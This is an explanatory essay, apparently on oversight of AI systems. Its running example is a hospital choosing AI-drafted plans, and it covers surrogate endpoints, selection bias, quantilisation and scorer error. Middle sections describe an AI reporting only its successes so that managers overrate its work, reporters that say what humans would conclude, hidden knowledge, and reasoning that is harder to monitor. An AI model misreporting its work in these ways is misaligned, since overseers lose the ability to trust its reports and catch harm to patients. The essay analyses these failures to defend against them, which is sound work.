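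Models' rankings on one widely reported test of social bias were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. A test can therefore look relevant and still measure something else.

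### When a good surrogate goes with a worse outcome

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early or easily measured event that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives high blood pressure as an example of a surrogate that works. Lowering it brings no immediate benefit a patient would notice, but many trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes.

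Extra heartbeats after a heart attack also seemed to be a good surrogate, because patients who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. But patients who took them died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months.

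The extra beats could predict which patients were in danger without predicting which treatments would help them, because a drug can suppress the beats and harm the heart in another way. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same distinction for changes to AI products and proves that a measure can make either kind of prediction without the other. The hospital must therefore calculate its correlations across plans, not across patients. Patients who wait less may well return less often, perhaps because staff see the simple cases quickly, but that does not mean a plan that shortens waits will reduce returns.

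Precise measurement doesn't solve this problem. Schultzberg took 183 changes to news headlines and had an AI judge rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both the change in clarity and the change in clicks were measured fairly precisely, but after correction for noise, the change in clarity explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the change in clicks. Clarity was probably the wrong thing to measure, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point.

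A judge can also distort a comparison by treating two groups differently. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, an AI judge recognises 90 per cent of good answers from the old version of a product and 87 per cent from the new one. The new version is 2 percentage points better, but the judge's scores make it look 0.25 points worse. Nurse readers who dislike an unfamiliar style of plan could bias the hospital's comparison in the same way, and a larger sample would only make the hospital more certain of the wrong answer.

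### How far should the other signals have risen?

The formulas so far describe unselected drafts. To check whether selection has changed the relation between approval and another signal, the hospital can predict how much that signal should rise in the selected group if there were only ordinary noise. This predicted-rise test is derived from standard regression theory and has three steps.

1. In a random sample of drafts, measure the correlation between approval and the other signal.
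2. Multiply it by how far the selected plans stand above the average draft in approval, in standard deviations.
3. Measure the other signal in the selected plans and compare its actual rise with the prediction.

Suppose the hospital keeps the 1 per cent of drafts with the highest approval marks, which average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The nurse readers' marks correlate with approval at 0.30, so they should rise by 0.30 × 2.67 = 0.80 standard deviations. The gap between the two is the ordinary shortfall and is not a sign of a problem. The last two columns show two invented results.

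| Signal | Correlation with approval | Predicted rise | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse readers | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Replay | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| One-day trial | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

In result A, every signal has risen by 40 per cent of the predicted amount. The simplest explanation is that value has risen by only 0.53 standard deviations instead of the expected 1.33, perhaps because very high marks often contain very large errors. In result B, two signals have risen as predicted and the replay has not. A smaller rise in a single hidden value cannot produce this pattern. Either the selected plans have some feature that lowers their replay scores without lowering their value, or the replay records a harm that the readers and the one-day trial miss.

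The test relies on several assumptions:

- The other signal rises with approval along a straight line, right up to the highest marks. A harmless ceiling can break this rule, for instance if patients in many trials already report no discomfort at all.
- The random sample and the selected plans come from the same AI system, with the same request.
- The other signal is a held-back signal.
- The people who supply the signal work in the same way for both groups and do not know which plans were selected.

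The prediction can hold even if the errors are not independent. But if the nurse readers share the managers' mistakes, the nurses' marks will rise as predicted along with those mistakes, so the rise is weak evidence that the plans are good.

This test is again imprecise, because multiplying by 2.67 also magnifies any error in the original correlation. With 400 random drafts and 40 selected ones, the hospital could reliably detect only shortfalls of about 0.6 or more, such as a rise of 0.2 where it had predicted 0.8.

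Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried a similar test in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. For one version of a language model, they learned how an AI judge's scores related to those of GPT-5, a more expensive AI judge. They then checked whether the same relation held on average for four other versions. It held for three. For the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, GPT-5's scores averaged 0.31 below the prediction. In such cases they recommend learning the relation again or making no claim about the version's quality. The check measured agreement with GPT-5, which may have blind spots of its own.

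### If value is not one thing

The three-signal formula and the four-signal check assume that all the signals reflect a single hidden value. Steiner's account of value, in which several perspectives on a person can conflict, suggests there may be no such value. A hospital plan can rate very differently on speed, safety, cost and treatment of staff, so a single number may be the wrong model.

Equal products in the four-signal check would not refute this. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many unrelated causes can produce the pattern of correlations that Spearman attributed to a single cause. Suppose value is the sum of 1,000 independent features of a plan, and the four signals record a random 250, 360, 640 and 490 of them without error. Approval and the nurse readers then have about 90 features in common, so their correlation is about 90 / √(250 × 360) = 0.30. The other correlations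 also match those in the original example, although there is no single hidden cause.

In this case, the formula still correctly gives approval's correlation with the sum of all the features, which is √(250 / 1,000) = 0.5. The formula stays accurate when people value several things if each signal records a fair sample of what matters, but real signals don't do this. The waiting-time log records only speed, and the register of returning patients records mostly safety.

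When signals measure different parts of value, an accuracy score depends on how much weight each part gets. Suppose speed and safety are unrelated across drafts, and approval correlates at 0.6 with speed and −0.2 with safety. Approval will then score as more accurate when speed gets more weight relative to safety.

| Weight of speed to safety | Approval's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.28 |
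| 1 to 3 | 0.00 |

The managers' marks are the same in every row, so collecting more of them would not show which figure is right. Somebody has to decide how much safety the hospital would give up for speed.

Signals can also correlate weakly without being faulty. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, which need not correlate for the total to be useful. The researchers found that many AI safety benchmarks with the same label agreed only weakly, but they don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because safety may have several dimensions. If the hospital applied the three-signal formula to signals like these, it could get an accuracy above 1 or the square root of a negative number.

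Plural value also makes the result of 0.280 against 0.168 harder to interpret. The extra agreement between managers and nurse readers may come from a shared bias towards simple drafts, or both groups may have noticed that some plans depend on one overworked ward sister, which last winter's records cannot show. The correlations would be the same whether the groups shared an error or knowledge of something that matters. All the hospital can do is find out what the two groups are responding to, for example by asking them about a few drafts that they marked well above the replay score. It can then ask whether the people concerned would count that feature as part of a good plan.

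When two signals disagree, the explanation therefore depends on whether they are meant to record the same part of what people value. If they are, as with the replay's count of harmed patients and the register of returns, at least one is wrong, and better measurement may show which. If they record different parts, both may be right, and the plan involves a trade-off. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs at least two signals for each part, obtained by different methods, as in Campbell and Fiske's scheme.

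The predicted-rise test can still be used if value is plural, because it compares each signal with its own forecast without needing a single hidden variable. In result B, the replay's failure to rise would still show that selection had changed something. Whether that change was a loss would depend on what the replay had recorded and how much the patients cared about it.

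## When evaluators cannot see what matters

The replay, the nurse readers and the one-day trial can expose a bad plan only if its harm shows up in something someone observes. Suppose the hospital lets the AI system carry out plans as well as write them, and the managers, the nurses and the replay team all learn what happened from the system's own reports. If a report leaves something out, they will all miss it. Adding more judges who read the same reports would not help, because their judgements would share the same error.

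### Judging what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed feedback of this kind. In their model, an evaluator reads a report, considers which courses of events could lie behind it, and judges the report by their average value. If G(s) is the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after reading report o, the report's apparent value is

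Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

summed over all courses of events. Raters then choose between two reports by their apparent values. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, so with enough comparisons it trains the system to maximise apparent value. The evaluator's values may be perfectly sound, but the evaluator applies them to events that may not have taken place.

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs software, and a hospital version can use the same numbers. The AI system sets up an online appointment book, which is worth 1 point to the managers. It can then try to connect the book to the laboratory. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The system can report the result either way, or report only a success. An unreported failure subtracts one more point, because the managers dislike not being told. When a report doesn't mention the laboratory,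 they cannot tell whether the system stopped after the first step or tried the second and failed. Their suspicion is the probability they give to a failure.

| What the system does | True value (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first step | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second step and reports either result | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
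| Tries the second step and reports only success | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the managers value silence at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 they give to an admitted failure. Reporting only success therefore looks best, at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is half a point lower than that of full reporting. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that evaluators overestimate the results by more on average than they would under the truly best way of acting, and the apparent value is higher. The definition does not require intent, and every sentence in the reports may be true.

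The second case shows overjustification, in which evaluators underestimate the results by less than they would under the best policy, while the results themselves are worse. The laboratory connection will probably fail, so the system should stop. But suspicious managers would read its silence as a hidden failure, so they rate it higher if it tries, fails and says so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan next week's.

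Managers cannot always get the best policy by adjusting their level of suspicion. Silence looks better to them than an admitted failure until their suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83 per cent. When the second step has an even chance of success, suspicion above that level leads to full reporting, which is the best policy. But when the chance is only 10 per cent, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. The system tries either way, reporting only success when suspicion is below 83 per cent and everything when it is above.

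Lang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the same events always produce the same report, any policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal policy that doesn't look best. The forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how deceptive inflation could grow during training. Raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward those they miss, so accidental misrepresentation gradually becomes more sophisticated. One participant objects that the same ratings also reward work that is actually good. That is true in the first case above, where the policy of reporting only success is still worth three times as much as stopping.

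### What feedback can and cannot recover

If the developers knew exactly what the managers believed when reading each report, they could try to infer from the managers' choices what the managers really value. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works.

Modelling the evaluators' beliefs fails when two different sets of values would give every report the same apparent value. A successful laboratory connection produces the same report whether the system is open, and would have admitted a failure, or secretive, and would have hidden it. If the managers think the two equally likely, their feedback determines only the average value of the two, which is 11. The true values are both 11, but 1 for the open system and 21 for the secretive one would fit just as well, however many comparisons the developers collected. A system that learned the wrong pair would prefer secrecy, even though its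 developers had modelled the managers' beliefs perfectly.

The feedback determines the true objective, up to a constant that affects no decision, exactly when no rival set of values fits the feedback equally well. This can happen even if some reports are ambiguous. In another of the paper's examples, the value of a course of events is the sum of the values of its steps, and the evaluator also sees clear reports of some of those steps. The clear reports provide enough information to interpret the ambiguous one.

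Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. That method failed in the fourth because the feedback left the values ambiguous. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

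Real managers do not hold a probability for every course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge a few features, such as speed and safety. Their mark is the sum of how strongly they believe each feature is present, weighted by how much they care about it. Suppose the managers give 8 to a draft they believe has a speed of 2 and a safety of 1, and 7 to one they believe has a speed of 1 and a safety of 2. The weights must be 3 for speed and 2 for safety. But if the managers believe that every draft is exactly as safe as it is fast, we can infer from their marks only that the weights add up to 5. In general, we can recover the weights when people's beliefs vary in as many independent ways as the features can.

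Once the developers have the weights, they can apply them to a plan's actual speed and safety instead of what the managers believed these to be. To do this, they need to know both what the managers believed and what the plan really does. Lang and Forré propose that large AI models could help describe people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested the proposal.

### What a model knows and what it reports

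If people cannot find out what a plan does, perhaps the AI system can tell them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted picture people like best. After some sequences, the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in place.

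A hospital system could predict next month's records in the same way. Suppose one plan leads to a patient's death at home, and no record shows it. To predict correctly that he will miss all his later appointments, the system may have to infer that he has died. It would then contain information that the managers would very much want. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of how to train a system to report such information.

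The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the records and gives that as its answer. The two reporters would answer the question of whether the patient is well as follows:

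| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He recovers, and a nurse confirms it by phone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He returns to hospital within the week | No | No | No |
| He dies at home, and the records look normal | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and the training data come from the first two rows, so both reporters fit the data perfectly no matter how many such cases the developers add. If somebody wrongly labels a case from the last row as "yes", training will favour the human simulator, because it gives the same wrong answer.

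Christiano and colleagues consider richer training data and ways of rewarding honest reporters, and find a counterexample to each. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any world that fits the records, then describe that world. Its answers would vary a great deal but would not reveal what had happened.

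These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works in the worst case, a much higher standard than a hospital applies to its other equipment. Which reporter ordinary training would produce is an empirical question, but the hospital could not answer it by testing the reporter on cases that the managers can already judge themselves.

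### Inspecting a random sample

The hospital can check a few plans far more thoroughly than the rest. Lang and colleagues suggest combining full observations with partial ones that take fewer resources, but they did not test this. How the hospital uses the results matters more than one might expect.

Suppose an inspector investigates one in ten reports, chosen at random after the system has written them, and corrects their marks. In the first laboratory case, reporting only success would still earn an average mark of 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.35, well above the 3.5 for full reporting. The hospital would have to inspect more than two thirds of all reports for full reporting to earn a higher average mark.

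It can do much better by multiplying each correction. If f is the share of reports it inspects, an inspected plan should get

mark + (inspected value − mark) / f.

With f = 0.1, a hidden failure that the managers marked −2 but that is really worth −5 gets −32 when inspected. The average over inspected and uninspected cases is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−32) = −5, its true value. The same rule raises the mark of the system that sensibly stopped from −2 to 28 when inspected, for an average of 1. Both of Lang and colleagues' failures disappear on average, but the marks become very noisy, so the hospital needs many of them before it changes anything.

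The method works only if inspectors can see the truth and the system behaves the same whether or not an inspection will follow. It is also likely to miss rare flaws. If sixty inspections find nothing wrong, it is unlikely that more than 5 per cent of plans have a flaw the inspectors would recognise. But a flaw that occurs in one plan in a thousand has about a 94 per cent chance of appearing in none of the sixty.

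An automated monitor can check everything instead of a sample. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all of the model's external use of tools for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. With full coverage, no problem is missed because it fell outside the sample. But the monitor can fail to detect a problem, so the hospital would still want people to inspect a random sample of what it passes.

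### Critique and debate

A second AI system could read each plan and look for what the managers have missed. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them. Both methods depend on people being able to check an objection more easily than they can think of it. A manager who would never have wondered about patients on blood thinners can look up the discharge rule once a critic mentions those patients.

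This works only if the critic has access to the relevant facts, doesn't share the planner's blind spots, and gives the managers something they can verify. The second condition is doubtful, since Hossain and colleagues found that even AI judges from different companies can share many of their errors, and a critic won't object to a mistake it shares with the planner.

A critic that is rewarded for winning will also object to good plans. Suppose one plan in ten has a hidden flaw, the critic always objects, and the managers uphold 70 per cent of sound objections and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, they uphold 7 sound objections and 18 unsound ones, so only 28 per cent of upheld objections are right. An upheld objection is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect the plan than as a reason to reject it.

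The hospital can estimate these rates by having someone remove an important safeguard from twenty of forty sound plans. The managers then read the critic's objections and judge all forty without knowing which plans were changed. The test covers only flaws that the person planting them could think of, so the rates may not hold for stranger ones.

### Judging after the consequences

Evaluators can also wait to give feedback until the results are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shoppers could not see whether a product had the feature and had to ask the chatbot. In ordinary training, an evaluator rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model first simulated what the shopper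 did and how the purchase turned out, and the evaluator rated the advice after seeing the simulated outcome.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said about the product. A false claim can then raise the shopper's hopes, but it cannot sharpen the simulated television's picture. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

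Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. Satisfaction rose under training with immediate ratings while true utility fell below zero, but both rose under training with hindsight.

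An AI model had taken the place of human evaluators during training, so the researchers tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each person used one of the two versions in one of ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
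| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Only their later ratings clearly showed which chatbot was better.

This is the strongest experimental result for any of these methods, but the task was easy. One fact settled whether a purchase was suitable, the chatbots gave prewritten answers, and the models were small. Liang and colleagues expect that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. A hospital's simulator would have to simulate what happens to patients after they go home. If it used only the hospital's records, it would show the managers that nobody had come back, which is what misled them before.

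Keeping the simulation independent of the chatbot's claims removes the reward for misdescribing an outcome, but not the reward for choosing an outcome that the simulator overrates. If the simulator underestimates the risks of early discharge, selection will still favour early discharge, even if the drafts describe it honestly. Waiting for real consequences avoids the simulator's errors, but it takes months, exposes patients to any harm the plan causes, and allows time for the plan to change the people who will judge it.

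### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to find out what a model has worked out by examining its internal state. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet an internal probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 96 per cent of the time, even for forms of argument absent from its training data.

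Most of this information was easy to get without a probe. Before answering, the model assigns scores to "yes" and "no", and the difference between them was usually larger for valid conclusions. This difference ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89 per cent of the time, but "yes" always scored higher than "no". Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The probe's advantage over the score difference was nearly 8 percentage points in this model and less than 1 in a model 13 times as large.

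Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to find out what is wrong when a model's answers are uninformative. If the output scores separate true from false, the threshold needs adjusting. If only the probe separates them, the answer leaves out something the model has computed. If neither does, there is nothing for such a probe to find. This happened when the model had to say where an ant would end a long walk on a grid, because it had not worked out the position. A hospital that questions its AI system about a patient at home should allow for the possibility that the system may not have worked out the answer either.

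Probes can also seem to work when they do not. When models wrote ordinary answers instead of a single word, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. So the hospital should compare any probe with a classifier given only the draft.

Getting correct labels is the harder problem. Villuri and colleagues could train their probe on the truth because logic determines which conclusions are valid. A probe trained on the managers' judgements might learn what the managers would conclude, as the human simulator does. To learn the truth instead, it needs cases where someone has established the truth by other means, and those cases must resemble the ones nobody can check.

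There is also little evidence from models that actually withhold something. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested ways of extracting secrets from models that researchers had trained to keep them, and some methods succeeded using only the models' outputs. But each secret came from a single round of training, and a longer conversation might have revealed it anyway. Concealment that develops over months of training on approval could be harder to uncover.

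A more convenient source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it may be getting less useful. In its September 2026 overview, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, so it concerns what a monitor could miss rather than what the model usually does. OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, though they base this on admittedly imperfect measures. A hospital that relies on reading its system's reasoning should repeat its tests with every new version.

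### Checking the measurements

Lang and colleagues assume that the system can change what people observe only by changing the world. A hospital plan can break this assumption, for instance by changing when the waiting-time clock starts. To detect this, the hospital needs a second measurement whose method the plan does not change, taken before and after the plan begins.

Suppose someone uses a stopwatch to time the waits of 50 patients before the plan and another 50 after it. Before the plan, the log matches the stopwatch. Afterwards, the log shows waits 35 minutes shorter, but it understates them by an average of 20 minutes, so the real improvement is 15 minutes. If the individual discrepancies have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the margin of error on the 20-minute average is only about 4 minutes, so 50 patients are enough to detect the discrepancy.

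The check works if the plan cannot affect the stopwatch or be designed around who will be timed. Christiano and colleagues consider independent sensors a sensible precaution but do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that disturb all the sensors together, and people would then have to keep adding new ones to protect themselves from their own AI system. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system whether the measurements are faithful. That requires a reporter that says what the predictor knows, and in 2024 Lang and colleagues still described obtaining one as an unsolved problem.

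### Flaws that leave no trace

Suppose a hospital's plan sends an eighty-year-old man home a day early, and he recovers less well than he would have in hospital. He doesn't return or complain, and his daughter attributes his weakness to his age. An inspector who visits him sees nothing unusual for a man of eighty. If everything the hospital can observe is just as likely whether or not the plan has this flaw, then by Bayes' rule those observations can't change the probability that the flaw exists. A plan with a 10 per cent chance of such a flaw still has a 10 per cent chance after a thousand inspections that find nothing wrong.

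Steiner's remark that a fault too hard to see is no fault at all does not apply here, because anyone who could compare the man's two possible recoveries would see at once which was better, but the hospital sees only one of them. The hospital may later find a measurement that the flaw would affect, such as how far patients can walk a month after they leave, and it can then detect that particular flaw. Until then, it can only make such plans less likely to reach the managers or to win their approval.

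## What to do when a gap is found

A hospital that has found a gap can lower its expectations, change how it chooses among drafts, or change the system that writes them. The right choice depends on the pattern of the gap. For example, managers who mistake a shortfall (less benefit than expected) for a reversal (harm) will give up a way of choosing that was helping their patients.

### Matching the response to the pattern

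In a shortfall, the selected plans beat ordinary drafts but deliver less than the managers expected. The hospital should keep choosing plans the same way but discount the forecasts. The easiest way to set the discount is to use the hospital's own record. If the last eight winners were forecast to cut the wait by an average of 60 minutes but cut it by only 25, the next winner with a forecast of 60 will probably deliver about 25. The discount can change whether the winning plan is worth carrying out. For example, a new rota that pays for itself only if it saves 40 minutes should not go ahead on a forecast of 60, because it will probably save only about 25.

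In a case of decorrelation, where the marks no longer track value among the finalists, the managers should stop ranking the finalists by their marks. They can choose the finalist that is cheapest or easiest to undo, or try several in different departments. They should first check that the marks have stopped being informative, because a low correlation among finalists is normal. In the model where approval and value correlate at 0.5, the correlation among the top ten of a hundred drafts is only about 0.23. Yet the highest-rated draft has a mean value of 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 for a random pick from the top ten. Ignoring the marks in that case would lose the hospital almost 0.4 standard deviations of value on average.

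If the curve reverses, the managers should select less strongly or in a different way. The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer drafts. In the three-plan example with early discharge, the managers do best with four drafts. If one kind of plan causes the fall, they can also rule it out before anyone ranks the drafts, for instance by requiring a doctor's signature for every early discharge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of repair patching in *MONA* and point out that it works only for faults the overseer can detect. The hospital should therefore plot the curve again after each patch, in case selection now favours some other bad plan.

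### Picking at random from the top

Quantilisation weakens selection without throwing drafts away. A quantiliser ranks the drafts by score and picks one at random from the top share q. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

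Suppose the hospital has 400 drafts in the proportions of the three-plan example. Eight of them send patients home early and score highest, but their true worth is only 0.4. The 196 drafts that move a nurse to the front desk (worth 0.9) score second, and the 196 that open an evening clinic (worth 0.6) score third.

| Pick at random from | q | Chance of early discharge | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
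| All 400 | 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| The top 200 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| The top 40 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| The top 20 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| The top 8 | 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Taking the single highest-rated draft would also give 0.40. The top half does best here because it leaves out all the clinic plans and only doubles the chance of early discharge.

No draft can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original mix. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee that follows from this. Let k be the average harm in an ordinary draft that the score misses. The average missed harm in the selected plan is then at most

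k / q.

If an ordinary draft causes 0.2 unnoticed returns a week on average, a plan from the top tenth causes at most 2 on average. The hospital needs an estimate of the average for ordinary drafts, which it could get by replaying a random sample of them. It doesn't need to know which drafts are harmful.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes no draft more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw. In this example, best-of-10 chooses early discharge 18 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent for the top tenth. A hospital that asks for only ten drafts therefore has about the same protection as one that picks at random from the top 40 of 400. Quantilisation is more useful when the long list already exists or can't be kept from growing.

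The guarantee allows for harms that the score misses, but it assumes the score doesn't miss large benefits. If a few drafts have great benefits that the score misses, these can cancel out equally great harms in the average, and the quantiliser may pick the harmful drafts without the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if missed effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only a random pick from the original mix has any guarantee. The hospital should therefore estimate missed harms separately, without subtracting missed benefits.

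Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks, using recordings of people as the original mix. In one, a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want. In all three tasks, quantilisers did better by the true measure than systems trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings only in a task with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The systems learned from a limited number of recordings and copied them imperfectly, so the theory did not apply exactly.

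The cut-off is hard to choose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small grid in which one tile displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, while one, two or four other tiles are worth 0.9. An ordinary learning system spent almost all its time on the false tile. A quantilising system collected about as much displayed reward and far more true reward, though its results varied more. The best cut-off depended on the number of good tiles, and a hospital would not know how many of its drafts were good.

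Farquhar and colleagues add that the right starting mix is hard to find. If developers have already trained the AI system on approval, even its random drafts may contain more harm than the hospital expects. Repeated choices also weaken the limit, because picking each of three successive steps from the top tenth can make a bad combination of steps up to 1,000 times as likely.

### Limiting the search by the size of the error

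Quantilisation uses the same cut-off however accurate the marks are. The remedy that Bakshi and Bose propose relates selection strength to accuracy, which they estimate from the hundred ranked pairs. Recall that the gain from selection can fall short of the apparent gain by up to σ × d, where σ is the spread of the error and d is the distance selection moves. Their rule chooses a lottery over the plans that makes

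apparent gain − σ × d

as large as possible. Each plan gets a chance of winning in proportion to how far its mark exceeds a threshold, and plans below the threshold get none. The less accurate the marks, the closer the lottery comes to giving every plan the same chance.

The hospital's forecasts average 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true cuts, so σ is 17.3 and the threshold is about −5 minutes. A draft with a forecast cut of 65 minutes then gets 3.2 times the average chance, so it wins about 3 per cent of the time in a pool of a hundred. This lottery guarantees an average gain of about 1.7 minutes over a random draft, whatever the distribution of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected cut is about 19 minutes, compared with 27.5 from taking the highest forecast. The hospital would then give up 8.5 minutes in exchange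 for protection against errors concentrated in the drafts most likely to win.

The rule had a similar drawback on the robot tasks. When the true results supplied the hundred comparisons, it completed the drawer and plate-sliding tasks in all 50 runs of each, whereas hard search had opened the drawer in only 11 of 20. But its average returns were 840 and 959, below the 898 and 1,111 that the copied policy earned without search. With the scorer trained on human labels, the rule led to no search. For the hopping robot, it improved on equal weighting, from 418 to 539. In the window-opening task, where hard search helped, the rule's caution reduced the benefit.

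Training several scorers and measuring how much they disagree is an easier way to estimate the error, but the estimate can be too low. Bakshi and Bose tried subtracting the disagreement among five scorers from their average score. The robot then opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs with computer-generated labels, but in only 1 of 10 with human labels. Disagreement understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Five reward models trained on the same managers' marks would also have this weakness.

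### Marking the plans that selection favours

The remedies so far leave the marks unchanged. Bakshi and Bose got their best results on the drawer task by improving them. They trained a scorer on 250 pairs of ordinary recordings, let the planner search with it, and then used another 250 labels on pairs from the planner's own attempts. Hard search with the new scorer had an average return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from ordinary recordings. When they also subtracted the disagreement among five scorers, the return rose to 975 and the drawer opened every time. That was about as good as using 2,000 labels from ordinary recordings, and better than the copied policy.

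These figures come from one task and ten runs, but the improvement makes sense because a planner's search favors states that its scorer overrates, and most of those states are missing from ordinary recordings. Labeling more ordinary recordings may therefore not cover them. When Bakshi and Bose pooled both researchers' labels of ordinary recordings, 500 pairs in total, hard search opened the drawer no more often than with 300.

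The hospital could have the managers mark 250 drafts, train its reward model on those marks, and use the model to choose a shortlist from a few thousand new drafts. It would then collect the next 250 marks on that shortlist. Whenever the reward model changed, the hospital would have to choose a new shortlist and collect marks on it, because a new model scores different drafts highly.

New marks help only if the people who give them can see the fault. If managers like early discharge on paper, asking them to mark fifty more early-discharge plans will train the reward model to score those plans even higher. The new marks should come from the replay team or from staff who have worked under similar plans. These cost more than managers' marks, so it makes sense to collect them for the plans that selection favours.

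### Using a second signal or holding it back

The nurse readers could also help choose the plan. Suppose approval has a correlation of 0.5 with a plan's value, the nurses' marks have a correlation of 0.6, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two has a correlation of 0.69. The winner out of a hundred drafts is then on average 1.72 standard deviations better than the mean draft, up from 1.25 with approval alone. The result improves because a bad plan wins only if both measures overrate it, which happens less often than one of them doing so.

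But the hospital can no longer use the nurses' marks as a check once they help decide the winner. When the marks play no part in the choice, they should rise by about 0.75 standard deviations for the winner, and a smaller rise would be a warning. Once they are included in the average that decides the winner, they will rise by about 2.2 standard deviations. That figure follows from the weights and the correlation between the two sets of marks, so it would be the same even if neither set had anything to do with value.

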